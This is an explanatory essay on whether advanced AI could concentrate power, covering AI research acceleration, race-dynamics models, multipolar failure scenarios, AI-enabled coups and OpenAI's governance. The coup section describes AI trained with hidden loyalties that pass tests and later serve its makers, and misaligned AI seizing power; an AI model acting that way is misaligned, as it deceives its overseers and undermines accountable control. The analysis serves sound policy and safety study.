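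If a private company solves alignment, Forethought expects the company's AI to answer by default to its chief executive or its governance. It thinks the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once AGI existed. The company could also give its power away, for example by publishing the model weights or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

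### Whether AI research compounds

According to Chan and colleagues, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI can do an expert's research at about today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. The AI researchers would make the software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them, and they would then improve the software further. New chips and factories take years, but a better model can start work on its successor almost immediately.

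Improvements also get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Economists measure this balance with a number called r, which is roughly how many times software's efficiency doubles when the total research behind it doubles. If r is 1, doubling the research doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes just as long. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is 1.2, the same doubling of research makes the workforce 2.3 times as large, and the next doubling comes sooner.

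Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited data and simple models, and there could be several bottlenecks. For example, training a frontier model can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are.

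The biggest dispute is over whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back automated AI research. If AI researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing and designing experiments better, a large automated workforce can keep speeding up progress. If every good idea needs a large test, the researchers will spend their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when prices change. A software-driven intelligence explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1 and mostly implausible if it is below 1.

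Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, because computing became much cheaper relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee. When they counted experiments close to the size of the latest models, it was about zero, because each experiment became more expensive as the models grew. We can't tell from the data which answer is right, because there are only 27 observations and they had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Much depends on whether AI becomes better than people at using small training runs to predict the results of large ones, which would loosen the bottleneck.

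Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes sceptics as expecting the physical work of designing and making hardware to hold back progress. This would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would also favour whoever already had the most chips.

### What the developers have seen so far

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called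 recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Both statements can be true. The approach he described includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that help can be valuable without making the whole process much faster. If AI did three-quarters of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish four times as fast, and adding more AI workers would not make it any faster. The October report is better evidence about speed because it looked at the whole process. Google's recent run of releases could also be due to spending, since its parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year.

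*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same point with a formal model. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because research requires every task to be done, further gains in efficiency alone speed it up less and less as long as some tasks still need people. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so it can't settle that dispute.

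Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes between carrying out a task specified by someone else, working out how to reach a goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. It accepts that a gap remains between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to start an explosion but are probably getting close.

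### How a few months become a large gap

Better algorithms have recently made AI software about three times as efficient each year. Suppose two developers have the same chips and make the same improvements, but one is some months behind. The table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's, assuming this pace holds throughout the lead.

| Pace of software progress | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
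|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace (3-fold a year) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Three times as fast (27-fold a year) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Ten times as fast (about 59,000-fold a year) | 2.5 | 16 | 243 |

A three-month lead gives a developer a somewhat better product at today's pace of AI progress, but if progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be like having 16 times as many chips.

But the follower is still only three months behind. When the leader's progress slows, the gap closes again. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2025, in a passage Whitfill and Wu quote, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI would help make smarter AI. That isn't enough by itself if the follower's AI does the same. The leader also needs chips that the follower can't get, or has to act to stop the follower while the gap is wide.

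A longer period of fast progress would give the leader more time, and its length depends on how far software can improve. Tom Davidson estimated that limit for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. He later conceded that his range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

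### How far apart the developers are

The leading American companies are very close. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on a general index in September, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous large model, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. A company with enough money and chips can evidently close a wide gap within a year. But the index can't measure models that developers keep private, and those are the ones that would do the research in an intelligence explosion.

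China's distance from the United States is harder to measure. The best open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test. Chan and colleagues note that such diffusion could help preserve checks on power. A lag of this size matters fairly little at today's pace of progress. If progress were ten times faster, even a three-month lag would be enormous, equivalent to 30 months at today's pace.

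The gap in chips is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The world's largest site had about that much in August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since then. That implies about 1.2 million H100s by November 2026, 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when the largest site would have about 36 times as much if the record kept doubling at the same rate.

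The largest site is only a rough guide, because a developer can spread its work over several sites. Chip production is a broader measure. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of that memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two advantages gives a gap in total computing output of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

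China can also buy chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The American lead therefore depends partly on export policy. It also depends on security, because a rival could close the gap in models immediately by stealing the weights.

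Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the leading developers but have so far stayed within months of them, which suggests that chips alone don't determine who is ahead. They kept up partly because others had published their methods and released their models. A developer that used its best models only internally would give rivals much less to learn from, and the difference in chips would probably matter more.

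### From better AI to power over everyone else

A large gap in capability isn't yet a decisive strategic advantage. A developer that is three months ahead needs a way to use its lead that takes less than three months. Forethought gives the example of a rapidly built army, which would need factories and raw materials. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. AI may also surpass people at hacking or mathematics long before it surpasses them in general, which would give governments more time to respond.

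Hacking is the most plausible way for the first developer to gain a decisive lead, because it needs no factories. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. If the leader could keep breaking into its rivals' data centres and spoiling their training runs, a three-month lead might last indefinitely. But AI can also quickly improve defences against hacking, and a country that can't train a new model may still have nuclear weapons.

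### Who could stop the leader

Forethought thinks that a private company is less likely than a government project to become a world government. The government of the company's home country starts out with far more hard power than the company does, can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to do so once it becomes extremely powerful.

This depends on officials noticing in time. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues say current reporting rules either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what companies must report. People with secret access to a very capable model might also use it to persuade the officials who could stop them.

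A seizure would also transfer the advantage to the government instead of removing it. Forethought expects that a government would step in and that the resulting project would be hasty and exclude other countries. A race between companies could therefore leave one country's leaders able to dominate other countries, even if no company could do so itself.

A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts until the leader shared its model weights. Withholding parts works slowly. If software alone drives an intelligence explosion, the leader can continue with the chips it already has, so suppliers would have to act well before anyone knew the explosion was coming. Threatening war is quicker but brings the dangers of a preventive attack.

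### What would change the estimate

| What to watch | A decisive lead looks likelier if | It looks less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole research process | Progress accelerates sharply while staff and chips stay about the same | AI does most of the work but progress stays on trend |
| Size of experiments | Small tests reliably predict how the largest models will behave | Each new generation needs larger tests |
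| Gap between leading developers | One stays well ahead through several generations | Rivals keep catching up within months |
| Models kept for internal use | They pull further ahead of released ones | Developers release their best models soon after training |
| Hacking | A leader can disable well-defended rivals repeatedly | Better AI helps defenders at least as much |

The speed of the whole research process is probably the most informative of these, because the leads measured so far are too small to let a developer dominate anyone unless research accelerates. DeepMind's October finding therefore lowers the estimated chance of a decisive lead, while a similar report showing that research had become several times faster would raise it greatly. The companies hold most of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it, including how they divide their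 research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would also help settle the dispute over chips.

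## Whether competition among many developers stays stable

If no developer gains a decisive lead, several will go on competing, and control over AI will stay divided without anyone having planned it. Competition has benefits, but between states it also carries a risk of war. Even without a war, a developer in a hurry could build something it can't control, or companies and governments could hand so much work to AI that people lose their influence, although nobody intended this.

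### How a close rival makes the leader less safe

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety or restraint to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of them. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

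Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

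(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity (e), because the laggard would undercut it at any higher level and a lower one would add risk with no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which is also a limiting case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

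The chance of a disaster is one minus the leader's safety:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In this version of the model, the leading team always builds the AI, but a rival close behind makes it build a more dangerous one. Halving the enmity between teams improves safety as much as doubling the lead. This supports joint projects and shared technology, even among teams that stay separate.

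The leading American developers had nearly equal scores on general tests in September 2026. Nobody can convert those scores into the model's units, but in the model, being nearly equal is the worst position unless the teams care little about who wins.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide how capable each team is, anywhere between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill counts compared with skimping on safety. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

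| What each team knows | Maximum 1, two teams | Maximum 1, five teams | Maximum 2, two teams | Maximum 2, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row, partly because the best two of five are likely to be closer together than two teams on their own. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and the maximum rises to 4, where the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

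Oddly, this model is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Teams take risks when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close, and a team without this information has less reason to. If teams already know their own capability, revealing everyone else's can help or hurt, depending on how much skill matters and how hostile the teams are.

### When luck and time matter

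In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a team with a small lead is only somewhat more likely to win. Cutting safety then improves a team's chances less, and the race is usually safer. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads nearly always decide the race. Otherwise it tends to make the race safer, because teams that discover a large gap between them compete less.

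Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up instead of giving in. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

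Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side's carelessness can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since every developer trains and tests powerful models. Each side's own caution then protects it less, so it takes less care. If both sides contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's capability, this can halve each side's safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which the laggard can catch up over time. It finds that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, then becomes more careful if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when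 it catches up.

The same paper warns that safety research can backfire. Suppose a laggard could win the race by deploying a technology with a disaster risk of d, and the leader would otherwise win safely. Deploying is worth 1 − d to the laggard and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so the laggard deploys if d is smaller than e. At an enmity of 0.3, it would not deploy at a 40% risk. If researchers cut the risk to 25%, it would deploy, raising the chance of disaster from zero to 25%. At an enmity of 0.9, it would deploy even at a 40% risk, so the same research would make everyone safer.

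This is a reason to be careful about sharing partial safety fixes between moderately hostile rivals, but a weak reason to hold back alignment research generally, because developers are already deploying frontier models.

### Whether rivals would stop if they could

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and tries to explain why stopping is difficult.

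One model has two firms, and each advance by the leading firm raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm keeps advancing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. Both may race until disaster is certain if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

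Faster detection isn't always better, though, because when trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The kind of information matters more than the amount. Teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues take risks because they know how capable their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need to know whether their rivals have stopped. So developers could let each other verify a pause without revealing how good their unreleased models are.

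Dasdan's preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026), is more pessimistic. It argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the payoffs meet certain conditions. Computer-checked proofs confirm the paper's theorems, but they don't establish what the payoffs are. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, the leading developers face something closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, which is easier to solve. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause between states is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible.

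*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains how a company could sincerely fear AGI and still race to build it. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a company, a disaster is worth −100, and there is a 20% chance of disaster if anyone races. A company that races with an even chance of winning can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −16. If it drops out and its rival continues, it can expect −20, because the disaster would hit it anyway. Both companies would be better off if neither raced, but as long as one races, the other expects to lose less by racing too.

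In one economic model of AI competition, dividing the same resources among more firms makes each firm spend a larger share on speed. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower can sometimes make everyone better off, because its rivals then slow down too. Cutting firms' resources can backfire. When there are few firms, extra resources may make the race safer because each firm has enough for both speed and safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists behind the model work. A limit on chips would therefore work better in some markets than in others.

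### Evidence from people and companies

These models assume that developers can gain speed by giving up safety, and that they respond to rivals by doing so. There is less direct evidence for these assumptions than the number of models suggests.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

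Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. In a later analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move just after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This fits the theory, but the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment. The experiment also didn't capture the danger that a careless AI developer poses to everyone else, since players endangered only themselves.

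Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes six years of Intelligence Rising, a board game that its academic designers use to simulate AI development. The results supported their worry that competition leads to reckless adoption. A game like this shows how a race might go wrong, but because its designers wrote the rules, it's poor evidence of how often real races would go wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a developer may lose customers to a less cautious one if it delays a release for more testing, and that many of the people AI could harm aren't the developer's customers. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence about how well these work over time.

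*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a shared AI model, and finds that competition between them encourages investment in safety but reduces the profits that pay for it. Customers will probably reward a company whose product doesn't leak their data or give bad advice. They have much less reason to pay extra to reduce a small risk of a worldwide disaster, since they would get nearly all of that protection if somebody else paid.

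The record of 2026 is also mixed. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings, while Anthropic delayed training its next model although its rivals had not promised to do the same. Neither case shows what the company would have done without competitors. OpenAI's executives, for example, might have dismissed the warnings anyway.

The Manhattan Project is a clearer case. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues' calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until after the first test. The government pressed on largely because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about the bomb, later said he would have done nothing to help build it if he had known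 Germany would fail.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Talk of a race can itself weaken safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the claim that countries have to give up safety oversight to win. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. AI companies have made similar appeals. OpenAI has warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030.

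Abiri rejects the three premises behind the argument for deregulating AI to gain a national lead. The first is that such a lead would last, but the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri replies that deregulation would also make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely.

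The reply to the first premise works at today's pace of progress, but if AI research accelerated sharply, a few months' lead could be worth much more. Whether the reply to the second works depends on the rule. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental standards, whereas the waiting period that Amodei proposes would slow developers down by design. Abiri's third point is the strongest, because a country can be safer even if it loses some speed to regulation.

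The argument for deregulation also assumes that going faster is in a country's own interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) thinks this isn't clear even for someone entirely selfish. The fact that companies and governments are racing shows only that they believe the prize is worth having.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

A world with many developers could also fail if someone misuses a technology that nearly everyone else handles responsibly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

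Nick Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they affect national security. And people's motives vary widely; many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

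Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output lasting over a decade.

If anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people would. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon. If a million people could make one, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them would use it. If a hundred million could, it is almost certain. Publishing the weights of a model that could design a pandemic pathogen would create a similar problem.

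Ordinary motives can also lead to catastrophe. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1940s had calculated a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to rule it out. Everybody would have been better off waiting, but the Americans might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. Or millions of people could each do a little harm for a little profit, as with carbon emissions, until the total became disastrous.

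Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that he has shown it to be true. The most serious objection is to the remedy. He thinks a civilisation would need constant surveillance of everyone in the world to protect against every weapon that an individual could make. Whoever ran that system could use it to stay in power permanently, so the remedy might be as bad as many of the dangers.

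Defensive technology is another option, at least for some dangers. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford to protect themselves against it, which is the idea behind Buterin's d/acc. Narrower controls can also help, such as letting only a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA. Neither approach guarantees a defence against a weapon nobody has thought of, but a government can adopt both without monitoring everyone.

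### Failure with no single culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells several versions of a story in which a catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting it. Companies start using AI to help managers, then let it manage staff directly. Those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other because they make deals faster than people can, and eventually they can mine, build and manufacture without anyone outside their network.

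The companies supply people with cheap goods, so it's hard to prove in court that they are harming anyone. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The versions of Critch's story differ in whether companies automate management or engineering first, and in whether banks fall behind or automate themselves. The ending is the same, which is Critch's main point. Competitive pressure drives the process, so fixing or closing one company won't stop it, because another will take its place.

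Critics of this scenario argue that if each company's AI served its owners, it would warn them that water was running out and work hard to secure some. An AI that let its owners die of thirst would, they say, be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the solution would be better alignment, not a theory of competition. One answer is that boards might order their AI to stop consulting them, because rivals that skipped such meetings would move faster. Small errors could then compound. If each of a thousand successive decisions preserved 99.9% of what the owners wanted, only about 37% would remain.

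Looking after people might also cost too little to put a company at a real competitive disadvantage. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 30% a year, while another spends 0.1% of its profits on people and grows by 29.97%. After a century, the second company is only about 2% smaller. Early on, though, looking after people could slow a company much more, because it means waiting for them to read reports and approve decisions. The claim that competition pushes companies to neglect people is most plausible during that period, and for companies whose AI is only roughly aligned.

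Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. Strikes and protests do less damage, and the companies that own the AI have more money to spend on lobbying. People can lose influence this way without any AI seizing power, and each step can look reasonable to the people who take it.

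However, people would still have votes and property. Pensioners don't work, yet they do well in most rich democracies. Norway has had huge oil revenues for decades without its government losing interest in voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still depends on people to work and to staff the state. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive when a government gets a lot of money from something other than its citizens' work, but they don't show that this would hold if nearly everyone's work lost its value.

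People with trustworthy AI advisers could also notice the drift and vote to stop it while their votes still counted. But a country that slowed automation alone might lose business to other countries and fall behind them militarily. Its citizens would need agreements with those countries as well as good advice. They would have more time to reach those agreements if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI adoption takes decades.

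### What a single controller would change

A single controller with no rivals could avoid the problems that competition causes directly. It would have no reason to skip a safety test to finish first. It could also stop countries from competing to offer the loosest rules, and it could slow automation without losing business to anyone.

A single developer without rivals could still have accidents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a firm keeps developing until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to itself. The model leaves out harm to anyone else, so a selfish monopolist could stop much later than the public would like. It could also misjudge the danger. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not react.

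Misuse would also remain possible. Controlling all new training wouldn't remove the models people have already downloaded, and preventing every attack would still require surveillance or good defences. If AI did all the work, a single government would need its citizens as little as competing governments would. It would face less pressure to neglect them, but if it did, they would have nowhere else to go.

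How the single controller came to power would matter too. Merging several governments' or companies' projects would remove some rivals and, with luck, some of the hostility. But if one developer had to beat the others to gain control, the winner would take everything, and the race would be most dangerous just before it ended.

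## Whether concentrated control can be kept accountable

A single controller could end the race, but everyone else would then need some way to stop the controller. The main objection to choosing one deliberately is that it may abuse its power or refuse to give it back.

Until now, rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and within three hours 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law.

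### How AI could replace the people who say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. If a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 95% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6%. If AI did most of their work and the plotters needed only five officers, the chance would be about 77%. Real officers watch each other, so obedience and refusal both spread, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer who could stop it by refusing.

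A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and the leader might not plan a coup until most of the people who could have refused to take part were gone.

The people running an AI project could also give the AI a hidden loyalty to themselves. The AI would behave normally in tests and serve its makers later. If the army and several ministries all used the same model, its makers would have influence in all of them. An AI that helped build its successors might pass the loyalty on to them.

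Exclusive access to advanced AI is a danger even if the AI is not disloyal. A few executives or officials may have a model that is far better at strategy, persuasion and hacking than anything available to the rest of the government. This would give them the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that could not resign or talk to a journalist.

A successful coup of this kind would at least suggest that alignment was working, since an AI able to take over a country would have handed control to the person giving the orders. But one contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting one would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check.

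None of this depends on how the leader got the AI. A company that wins a commercial race can train a hidden loyalty into its AI as easily as a project set up by treaty can, and a president who seizes the winning company gets the same exclusive access. A developer that wins by competition may be harder to hold to account, because it never agreed to terms that outsiders could accuse it of breaking. If one developer will pull far ahead anyway, refusing to choose a controller only means that nobody sets conditions in advance. But creating a monopoly when rivals would otherwise stay close introduces a danger that competition would have avoided, which is why Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging the Western projects.

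### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own executives, seize power illegitimately. They also think military AI should obey the law rather than one commander. They want outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and they want developers to share their strongest models with several parties so that no small group has abilities nobody else can match. Governments, they say, should buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model can't control everything.

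Most of these safeguards depend on someone outside the project having real access to it. Whoever controls training can remove a rule against coups, and an auditor can't find a hidden loyalty in a model that the developer doesn't hand over. A rule against illegitimate power is also hard to write. If it only forbids illegal acts, it may not stop a president who has packed the courts, but an AI that refuses on broader moral grounds is making a political judgement that nobody elected it to make. Using several suppliers avoids this problem because nobody has to define a coup beforehand, but a single national or international project would have to give up this safeguard.

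The record of existing checks is short and mostly discouraging.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

In 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI. Its directors had a duty to make AGI benefit humanity, not to make money for investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

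Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced that it had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Good Morning America. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was chief executive again four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

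OpenAI later published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust between him and the board. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but hastily and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they didn't have the staff to run OpenAI without him. Employees can be a check on a leader, as Davidson and colleagues hope, but here they protected Altman from the board. If AI had been doing most of the company's work, the employees' threat to resign would have mattered much less, and the result might have depended on whose instructions the AI followed. The board could have kept the company running without Altman if the AI followed its instructions, while Altman could have ignored the board if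 the AI followed his.

### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. When the directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe to release, but the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release even if the model meets the company's own standards.

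At first the foundation and the company had the same directors, except that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat only on the foundation's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, notes in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* that the power to dismiss directors is worth much less when those same directors hold it. One condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) was that within a year at least two foundation directors should not sit on the company's board. The second such director, Paul Christiano, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

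A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman now provides a little evidence. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony and finds it encouraging, though Kolter did not explain when or why the committee had requested the delays.

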